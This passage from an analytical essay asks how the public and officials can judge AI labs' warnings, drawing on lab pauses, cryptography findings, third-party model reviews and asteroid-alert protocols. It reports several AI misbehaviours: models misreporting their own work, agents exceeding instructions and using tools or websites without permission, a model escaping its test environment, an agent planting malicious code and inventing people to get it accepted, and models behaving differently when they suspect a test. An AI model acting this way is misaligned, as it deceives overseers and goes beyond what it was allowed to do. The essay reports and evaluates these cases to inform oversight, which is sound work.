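The score also penalises exaggeration. A lab that thinks an attack is 40 per cent likely can expect to score 0.24 if it reports 40 per cent and a worse score, 0.28, if it reports 60 per cent. But that penalty is small compared with the profit from delaying a rival, and an outsider would need to see roughly two dozen such predictions to be fairly confident that the lab was inflating them.

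A lab could also get a good score by choosing easy questions. If it gave a 99 per cent chance that its next model would be better at programming, it would almost certainly score well without telling anyone anything new. The remedy is to compare its score with those of other forecasters who answer the same questions.

Repairs may prevent the harm a lab predicts, so the lab should also predict things that repairs can't change, such as whether outsiders will be able to repeat the attack on unrepaired copies of the control systems.

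If a prediction would be dangerous to publish in full, a lab could publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the text, and release the text later. Anyone could then recompute the code to confirm that the lab hadn't changed the text. The lab would have to number its hashes and reveal every text by a fixed date. Otherwise it could publish hashes of several contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

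### Why rare events make a record slow to build

Suppose one in every hundred new models causes a serious accident. A forecaster who correctly gives each model a 1 per cent chance of causing one will get a Brier score of 0.0099 over a hundred models. Someone who insists that there is no danger will score 0.0100, which is almost the same, even though that person would never take a precaution.

Waiting for accidents doesn't work much better. If a lab said that each new model had a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident, an outsider could reject that figure with 95 per cent confidence only after 59 models without one. At six models a year, that would take almost ten years.

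A lab can build a record faster by predicting more common events, such as whether outside testers will confirm its findings or how soon rivals will catch up. The grid warning depends on these questions, so a good record on them would be useful. It would be weaker evidence for the lab's estimate of how much damage an attack would do.

### Labels and withdrawals

A lab could also label each message by kind, from general risk statement to emergency warning, with little effort. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview combined a specific finding with a precautionary notice about severe consequences. If Anthropic had labelled the two separately and set a date for reviewing each, critics would have found it harder to use doubts about the consequences to argue against the finding.

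When a warning fails, the lab could withdraw it publicly and explain whether it was wrong about the capability, the deadline or the likely harm. If precautions might have prevented the harm, the lab should admit that it can't tell whether they did, rather than claim a success. Labs have little incentive to be this open. Garrity fairly used the withdrawals in Anthropic's Glasswing ledger to question the company's accuracy, but a lab that never withdrew anything would deserve more suspicion.

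Anthropic's ledger is one partial example of a lab keeping a public record, and OpenAI has published another. On 22 November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released some of the company's internal measurements of perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used the figures for 13 models to calculate how fast OpenAI was progressing. The logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Labs had been talking about acceleration for months, and now outsiders had numbers to examine. But outsiders still have to trust the measurements, because OpenAI made them on a dataset drawn from its own code.

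Pachocki also expects "further transformative capabilities" once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). Its measurable threshold makes this prediction more precise than most general risk statements, but nobody could give it a Brier score unless he added a probability and a test, such as whether the first model past 0.70 can complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks in most of its attempts. The threshold also doesn't carry over to other labs. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into smaller pieces, which makes each piece easier to predict and the models look closer to the threshold than they are.

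Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for publishing them "at a real cost to itself". A lab can make much larger sacrifices to show that it is sincere.

### Anthropic's delay

A sacrifice is a *costly signal* if a sender who didn't believe the message would be unwilling to make it. The size of the sacrifice matters less than who would make it, since companies spend large sums on advertisements that their executives don't believe.

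The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. It applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

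Amodei's argument that the delay is a large sacrifice depends on how close the competition is. If a lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is half its lead. He also wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gave a more mixed verdict, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act.

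A lab that didn't believe its own warnings might have announced the same delay for several reasons. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a serious loss. The company was also facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies, and even a cynical company might have wanted to placate them. Amodei himself wrote that many people joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that these practices sometimes attract customers too. He offers this as a reason for other labs to copy Anthropic, but it also means that caution can be in a lab's own interest. By contrast, Coxon gave up his unvested shares when he resigned.

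Outsiders also can't see what Anthropic would otherwise have done. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. That offers some protection, but only if employees agree on what counts as a fake pause.

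#### How much time does it buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research and development would continue. He thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over its own development, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

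Two or three days benefits the public little, but a signal can be expensive without achieving anything. If Anthropic sells its next model six weeks later, it loses six weeks of sales whatever happens to dangerous capabilities. Still, Lifland's estimate weakens Amodei's argument about the race, because a lab whose research hardly slows down probably isn't giving up half its lead.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed that AI would escape human control after six more generations of Claude, and that no progress would happen during each wait. Even on those generous assumptions, Anthropic would delay the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Amodei suggests that the law should impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first,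 but Häggström objected that Amodei won't adopt it unless rivals have to do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

Häggström's objection would be decisive if stopping alone were clearly safer. Amodei thinks it isn't, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the reasoning with invented odds. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when your lab leads and 60 per cent when a rival does, stopping alone is a bad bet, even though leading still carries a terrifying one-in-five chance of disaster. A sincere lab could therefore offer only 14 days, but an insincere lab could make the same offer, so we can infer little from the offer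 about what Anthropic believes.

#### Should the leader set the pace?

In September, Karpf (2026) responded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that first called for a slowdown. He accepted that Amodei was sincere, but objected that Anthropic was winning the race and would benefit from everything the essay proposed. He argued that Anthropic shouldn't decide how fast everyone goes and that the industry shouldn't shape its own regulation. He added that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went ahead with its listing on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most any company ever has, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

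The six-week delay partly answers Karpf because it restrains only Anthropic. But a delay is easier for a leading lab than for one struggling to catch up, so the same six weeks would have been stronger evidence that a third-place company believed its own warning. Postponing the share sale would have been harder to explain as good business than the delay.

### OpenAI's shelved model

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two other ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's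 head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

A lab with no fear of catastrophe might well have done the same. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work, and shelving a defective product makes ordinary business sense. The timing was also delicate. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an earlier pause, in August, had followed an unreleased model's escape from its test environment. Anthropic says no incident prompted its own delay, which makes that delay harder to dismiss as damage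 control.

OpenAI's sacrifice was easier to see, though. It had a more capable model nearly ready to sell and stopped the launch because of its own test results. That is decent evidence that the company takes those tests seriously when they conflict with a release date, which makes its specific findings more believable. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders believe their statements about human extinction. The loss was also fairly brief, since the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

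### How far can one lab get?

The official deciding about the grid had a 20 per cent suspicion that a careful lab was now exploiting its good record, which cut belief in its warning from 68 to 17 per cent. If the lab makes a sacrifice that an opportunist would be half as likely to make as an honest lab, the suspicion falls to 11 per cent and belief in the warning rises to 25 per cent. If an opportunist would be only a tenth as likely to make it, belief rises to 49 per cent. The recent delays look closer to the first kind of sacrifice, though nobody can measure this.

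Even if a lab made a sacrifice that no opportunist would make, it could restore belief in its warning to only 68 per cent, because honest labs also make mistakes. That is more than enough to justify the $5 billion repairs but too low to justify the $40 billion order. Better tests and a long scored record could raise that limit, but slowly.

A lab could make its warning more believable by changing what it stands to gain or lose. It could promise to withhold its own model for as long as it wants the government to hold back its rival's, which would remove much of the commercial reason to lie. Or it could agree to forfeit $1 billion if the grid attack turned out not to work. A lab that was 90 per cent sure of its finding would expect to lose $100 million, while a lab that was bluffing would expect to lose nearly the full $1 billion. Unlike a six-week delay, the forfeit would cost a bluffing lab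 much more than an honest one, but somebody other than the lab would have to test whether the attack works.

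## When does outside confirmation make a warning believable?

A forfeit works only if somebody outside the lab tests the claim, and the official deciding about the grid would want such a test anyway. Within a few days in late 2026, outsiders assessed two sets of AI discoveries about encryption. Cryptographers published their verdict on one set alongside the evidence, and hardly anyone disputed it. In the other case, intelligence agencies vouched for a discovery without saying what it was. Companies and investors took that warning seriously but couldn't agree on what it meant.

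### How the encryption works

Most secure connections on the internet begin with a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to undo. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 and get 3,233, but finding those factors from 3,233 takes longer. With numbers of 600 digits or more, no known method can do it in a useful time on an ordinary computer. RSA, an encryption method from 1978, relies on this difficulty. A newer method, which uses *elliptic curves*, starts at a point on a curve and hops to other points by a fixed rule, a secret number of times. Outsiders can see where the hops end but can't work out how many there were.

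A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one, but in 2024 NIST published its first finished standards for *post-quantum* encryption, which is meant to resist such a machine. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on *lattices*, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. The standards use structured lattices, which have a repeating pattern that makes the encryption more efficient, but an attacker might be able to exploit it.

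### The lattice papers

Unreleased Claude models found a way to exploit the pattern. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic sent drafts of the results to several independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November.

The public heard rumours before it heard the results. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, describes how *Nature* speculated on 26 November about a potentially devastating breakthrough. Two days later the Guardian reported that AI labs were sitting on findings that could upend the security of the internet. Then a cryptic post on X led people to the new website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which listed 21 respected cryptographers and promised a statement. They had formed the group to give measured advice about this sort of discovery, but many people took its existence as proof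 of a catastrophe. (Having "incident" in the name can't have helped.)

Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. The main one describes an attack on structured lattices that would run on a quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, treats the attack as a real theoretical advance but not a practical threat to current standards. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with 302 digits, against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need much less computation, and even those are far beyond anyone's reach.

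An invented example shows how an attack can be an advance and still be useless. Suppose the old attack on a lattice of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, while the new one takes 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ *n*)². At size 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2¹²⁸⁰. At size 65,536, the old attack takes 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps and the new one only 2⁵¹²⁰, so enlarging the lattice would add much less security than expected. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead keep the relevant size at 256 and become stronger by combining more blocks of that size.

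Besides reassuring people, the group said it expected the attack to improve soon and urged NIST to standardise more methods that rely on different mathematics. It also recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break today's methods with far less effort than the new attack requires.

At the time, critics complained about the attention the result got, but hardly anyone disputed the result itself. Matishak and Martin reported a backlash from security experts, who pointed out that useful quantum computers were still years away. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin called the result academically very interesting but of little practical use to anyone without a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe".

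The review took exactly two weeks, the same time the official in the grid case has to decide. That is encouraging, although the rumours had started by the tenth day.

### The warning of 2 December

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued their joint statement about encryption in use. In a separate advisory, the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to list the encryption they used and replace weaker methods. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also issued a statement backing the faster move. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes a mathematician who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

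The agencies didn't name the discoveries, the companies behind them or the encryption they affected, so many readers connected the warning with the lattice papers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's advisory as following from Anthropic's disclosures. Matishak and Martin wrote that the connection was unclear and noted that the NSA had left its lattice-based standards unchanged, which would be odd if lattices were the problem.

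Readers also struggled to reconcile the joint statement's reassurance with the NSA's call for haste. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented the NSA as disagreeing with the rest of the government, although the NSA had signed both documents. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) reports that some people took the NSA to mean that all cryptography was broken, others that everything was fine, and others that it depended.

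Both messages make sense for the NSA's own audience. A spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, once a method exists. Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, so each month of delay gives spies another month of messages to store. Most people don't have secrets like that, and the agencies could have briefly explained this to those worried about their bank accounts.

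#### Reading between the lines

Engineers tried to work out the secret from the NSA's wording. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the agency told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two of the larger ones, a group that includes the 256-bit curves used across much of the internet. It didn't list RSA. It also accepted a combined method it had previously advised against, apparently because that method was already widely available. Valsorda, who maintains a respected encryption library, concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

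This inference is clever, but the NSA normally recommends only one option in each family, as Garrett explains, so leaving a curve off the list doesn't mean it is insecure. None of the methods that the NSA told operators to remove had its approval for national security systems in the first place.

People who had received private briefings didn't clear up the confusion. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had received one and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) recounts that he had first told people "do not ignore this", but later walked back his statements and told them to follow the NSA's guidelines. A chief executive with a briefing and an engineer with only the public documents gave different impressions of RSA,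 which protects much of the internet.

Some investors acted without waiting for confirmation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell to a two-year low while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. People online speculated that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

#### Clearing up the confusion

On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and valid, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He told journalists that it concerned encryption in use and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and he told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the most important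 systems but stressed that it wasn't optional.

NIST (2026) said the same day that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported, remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and wanted organisations to move to them faster. This did little to confirm the warning, because NIST named no vulnerable methods and apparently wasn't referring to the secret discoveries. Soghoian adds that the statement came out late in the day and that NIST didn't link to it from its home page.

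On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the agencies had been referring to the companies' own findings, which had nothing to do with the lattice papers. The White House shared their statement. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026) that bank accounts weren't being drained and that nobody needed to hoard food. It had taken three days to move from "no immediate and widespread threat" to reassurance that an anxious person could use.

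The next day, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's private request (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One of the sources said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first.

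### Why the first review went better

| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Who found them** | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| **What they affect** | Encryption meant for the quantum era | Some encryption now in use |
| **Who vouched for them** | A panel of named cryptographers | American and British agencies |
| **What outsiders could check** | The papers and proofs | Nothing directly |
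| **Main complaint** | Too much fuss over a theoretical attack | Too little information |

The agencies' warning shows that official confirmation can make people take an AI lab's finding seriously. Google and Mozilla sped up their move to newer encryption, and the British prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, as reported in The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). When Anthropic published far more detail about lattices under its own name, many experts told people to calm down. But the two findings were too different for a fair comparison, because a weakness in encryption already in use would have caused more alarm whoever announced it.

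The agencies confirmed that something was wrong, but the public still had to guess how bad it was. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blames the lack of details for the increasingly dire speculation. Soghoian's understanding is that the people who knew more had promised secrecy, and he reports that they risked losing access to the most important news of their careers if they spoke. He argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA.

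Details help attackers, which is a persuasive reason to withhold the method of attack, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing. It is a less persuasive reason to withhold the names of the affected systems. If Valsorda guessed them correctly within hours, foreign intelligence agencies probably did too, and secrecy mainly kept the information from ordinary engineers. If he guessed wrong, engineers were rushing to replace encryption that was fine. Still, naming the systems would have encouraged many more people to look for the flaw, and only someone who knows how hard it is to find can judge how much that matters.

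The number of organisations involved is also a poor guide to how much confirmation there was. Eight companies backed the NSA, but two of them had made the discoveries, and the companies endorsed faster migration, not the underlying mathematics. Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and the public can't tell whether the NCSC's own mathematicians worked through the attack or passed on the NSA's conclusion. If they worked through it, Britain's statement was a valuable second opinion; otherwise it added as little as the duplicate endorsements in the grid calculation. The strongest independent evidence may be that Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, though they haven't said whether they found the same ones.

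People can also apply a reviewer's reassurance to claims the reviewer never examined. The review group assessed only the lattice papers, which proved harmless. The Guardian's report that labs were withholding significant findings turned out to be roughly correct, but the harmless papers made it tempting to dismiss all the weekend's rumours, and Knodel wrote on 3 December that people were "largely fine". The group hadn't disputed the Guardian's claim, because Anthropic hadn't asked its members about everything the labs knew. Reviewers could guard against this by listing what they didn't examine.

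### Why encryption is an easy case

Cryptographers can check a mathematical proof without using or trusting the AI that found it, and the same was true of the attack on HAWK. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. Experts still have to judge what the result means for real systems, as Knodel points out, but they can do that from published documents too. The review group used AI models to help estimate the cost of the attack.

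The agencies also asked most organisations to bring forward work they already planned to do. NIST's new standards had existed for two years, and about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. If the warning proved exaggerated, these organisations would have spent the money early, though Soghoian fears that a rushed migration could take down important systems.

The NSA asked the labs to stop one line of research, but no official asked them to stop building or selling their models. Anthropic lost almost two months of that research, according to one of Reuters' sources, who also worried that Chinese models might be only 90 days behind. Anthropic and OpenAI, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. If a pause in one small field caused this much friction,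 a request to stop training models would cause far more, and everyone affected would examine the evidence for it much less charitably.

### METR's review of Anthropic

A company can't give outsiders a proof they can check of how its model behaves, so someone has to examine the model or trust the company's account of it. Anthropic claimed in its risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published a review of that claim on 20 October.

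METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

The last point largely undermines the reassurance. If an evaluation might find nothing even when there is a danger, finding nothing is weak evidence of safety. METR had other reasons to think the risk was low, mainly that the models' abilities were limited. But those limits are disappearing quickly, so the same report about a more capable model would deserve much less trust.

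METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR told readers this without revealing the examples. This is a good argument for letting reviewers see confidential material, and an even better one for letting them publish their conclusions.

The review came out about three months after the date it assessed, which is reasonable for a periodic report but too slow for an emergency.

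METR was reviewing a reassurance, whereas in an emergency a lab would ask a reviewer to confirm bad news. People who dismiss the labs' warnings might suspect that an organisation that studies AI risk finds danger too easily. METR's agreement that the risk was low helps answer that suspicion, because it shows that METR doesn't always find danger.

### When a lab refuses access

Britain's AI Security Institute had better access to Anthropic's models than most outsiders. In September 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with configurations and security information that weren't public. They had looked for ways around early safeguards, and Anthropic had changed its defences in response.

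*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic then declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision worried officials. The government said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and neither side said the relationship was over.

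The timing looks bad for Anthropic because, a few weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 runs of a cyber test. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

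A cynic would conclude that Anthropic shut out a tester that had embarrassed it, but there are more innocent explanations. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off Anthropic's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic had since paused some external cyber evaluations while it improved security. Mythos 5.1 was also available only to selected American organisations, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the institute had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction.

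Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs in a simulation, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5, but cautioned that the simulation didn't predict behaviour in the real world. The institute was well placed to check whether the model had improved that much, but the decision, whatever the reason for it, prevented a check before the release.

A lab that wanted to issue an emergency warning would presumably let testers in, but a tester who gets in only when the lab wants support will have seen an unrepresentative sample of its models. The institute could call Mythos Preview a better attacker than earlier models because it had run the same tests on those models. A tester who hasn't done so can confirm that a new model broke into a simulated power station, but can't say whether last year's model would have done the same.

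### Models that suspect a test

Outside testers now learn less even from full access, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the next model in the series, considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic also found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than the company's other recent models, and acknowledged that this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

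Volkswagen's diesel cars caused a similar problem. Their software recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions until it was over, so regulators accurately measured emissions that were lower than those on the road. A model that behaves better whenever a situation looks artificial would also do better in tests than in real use, even if nobody programmed it to.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens some warnings more than others. If a model takes over a realistic copy of a grid's control systems, it can do so whether or not it thought the grid was real, so the grid warning's main claim would still hold. A warning that a model will attack people without instructions is more vulnerable, because a critic can say that the model recognised a contrived scenario and played along. A test in which the model does nothing dangerous is the hardest to interpret. The model might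 have held back because it suspected a test, and an outside tester might then refuse to confirm a real danger.

An official should give more weight to a tester who reproduces a dangerous capability than to one who fails to, because the second tester may need more time, different tests, or records that only the lab has of how the model behaved in ordinary use.

### What makes a confirmer count

How much a confirmation should change an official's mind depends on whether the confirmer has its own access to the evidence, has its own money, can publish what it finds, and has disagreed with labs before.

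| Confirmer | Own access | Own money | Freedom to publish | Record of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRG | Drafts of the papers, two weeks early | Members work for universities and companies | Published with the papers | New, and contradicted the rumours |
| NSA | Details of the secret findings | Yes, from government | Withholds most of what it knows | Mostly secret |
| NCSC | Classified information from the NSA | Yes, from government | Limited by secrecy | Corrected the confusion over lattices |
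| AI Security Institute | When the lab agrees | Yes, from government | Has published critical results | Reported Mythos 5's unauthorised actions |
| METR | Confidential examples as well as the public report | Mainly donations | Published its criticisms | Called Anthropic's evidence inadequate |

*Access* matters most for claims about models. A tester needs to choose its own tests and run the model without safeguards, or it may repeat the lab's mistakes. The US government has a voluntary arrangement to see some models before release, but the grid warning also depends on a rival's model, and the rival has no reason to grant access.

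*Money* includes both who pays the reviewers and who pays for the tests. Running a frontier model thousands of times is expensive, and a tester that relies on free access from the lab could lose it. Government funding avoids that problem, but a government agency may have interests of its own. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and Soghoian writes that many cryptographers regard it as a malicious actor. Its warning was convincing partly because better encryption makes codes harder to break, so the warning went against the agency's own interest. On other subjects, a warning might serve its interests.

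*Freedom to publish* has to cover unfavourable verdicts. Suppose the lab in the grid case privately consults three independent reviewers, each of whom would endorse 90 per cent of true warnings and 5 per cent of false ones. About 14 per cent of false warnings would get at least one endorsement, which the lab could publish while withholding the other verdicts. An official who saw the endorsement and didn't know about the other reviewers would put the chance of danger at 88 per cent instead of about 75. The lab could prevent this by naming the reviewers before any of them replied. The NSA's proposed rules could make this problem worse in cryptography, because a reviewer with a security clearance may be unable to publish any verdict.

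A *record of disagreeing* is the hardest of the four to acquire quickly. An official learns nothing from the judgment of a body that has endorsed every claim a lab ever made, or of one that has called every model dangerous. The most persuasive record includes disagreement both with labs and with people who raise alarms. The review group told an anxious public that the lattice attack wasn't a practical threat, so people will have a reason to believe the same cryptographers if they one day say that an attack is. But that is only one reassuring statement, and the group hasn't yet had to contradict a lab about anything that would cost the lab money.

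None of the five has everything the grid warning would need. The AI Security Institute comes closest, since it has made critical findings and has already run simulated attacks on industrial equipment. But it is British, so an American official might hesitate to rely on it, and its access depends on the lab's goodwill. It would also need to know the model before the emergency began. A tester who last saw the lab's models two versions ago could spend much of the fortnight learning to run the new one.

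## Do triggers and procedures fixed in advance help?

A lab and a government could save much of that fortnight by agreeing beforehand who will test the model, what result counts as an alarm and who must respond. A published agreement of this kind, called a *pre-committed protocol*, can also make a warning easier to believe. A lab that has to warn whenever a test gives a certain result can't time the warning to hurt a rival or help a share sale, or invent a threshold to fit the result it got. Listeners will also already know what they are being asked to do.

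A bad test result is stronger evidence of danger if the lab chose the test in advance. Suppose a lab can choose among 20 tests of whether a model threatens the grid, and each test wrongly indicates danger for 5 per cent of safe models. If the tests err independently, at least one will indicate danger for about 64 per cent of safe models. An official who initially put the chance of danger at 5 per cent should raise it only to about 8 per cent after hearing that at least one test indicated danger. If the lab had named a single test in advance, and that test caught 80 per cent of real dangers, a bad result should raise the official's estimate to about 46 per cent.

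### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers have a warning protocol that worked much as they intended. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which connects observatories and space agencies, issues a formal notice when an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth passes 1 per cent. A telescope in Chile first observed the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*. IAWN issued its notice on 29 January 2025, after the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 had passed the threshold.

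In its first notice, *Potential Impact Notification 2024 YR4*, IAWN said that astronomers could watch the asteroid until early April and then not again until 2028. It said the odds of impact might rise to a couple of tens of per cent by April, but would more likely fall back below 1 per cent. After the notice went out, but before anyone knew whether the odds would rise or fall, the network's steering committee decided when it would write again. According to IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee*, it would do so if the odds passed 10 per cent (the agreed level for planning on the ground), fell below 1 per cent, or were still above 1 per cent when the asteroid faded from view.

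The odds peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February. Six days later, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put them at 0.004 per cent, a figure calculated by NASA, the European Space Agency and the NEODyS service. IAWN addressed the notification to the UN's space office and to the group of space agencies that plans missions against asteroids.

The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit Earth often rises before falling to zero. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, and that Earth, nearly 13,000 kilometres wide, is somewhere on that line. If the asteroid is equally likely to cross at any point, the chance of a hit is 1.3 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent. Further observations may then shorten the line so that Earth is no longer on it, and the chance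 falls to zero.

The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* explains that astronomers also grade asteroids for the public on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10. The scale combines the odds of a collision with the damage it would do, so it avoids the problem WHO had in 2009, when its pandemic phases measured only spread. 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which is for asteroids that could cause local destruction. The asteroid Apophis, which reached level 4 in 2004, was too large for level 3.

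Live Science's *'Potentially hazardous' asteroid 2024 YR4 was Earth's first real-life planetary defense test* described the episode favourably, even though the threat did not materialise. But a headline doesn't measure public trust. Only surveys from before and after the warning could show whether people who remember the 3 per cent chance of impact now believe astronomers less.

If the astronomers' odds are accurate, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that only just reach the 1 per cent threshold for a notice will miss, a far higher false-alarm rate than for tornado warnings. People can tolerate this because the response involves little more than further observation and some planning. Astronomers also have advantages that AI labs lack. They don't profit from exaggerating, several centres can calculate the odds separately, and better observations usually show within weeks whether the asteroid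 will hit.

### What the labs have promised

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. Under all three, the lab must act if a model reaches a certain capability. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits the labs with clear triggers but objects that these mostly concern a lab's own safeguards. The labs have no agreed way to pass an alarm to one another or to anyone else.

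The table compares the terms under which outsiders would hear of a danger, excluding legal requirements. The terms for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are from 2025 and may have changed since.

| Policy | What triggers it | Who hears | How fast | May the lab change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
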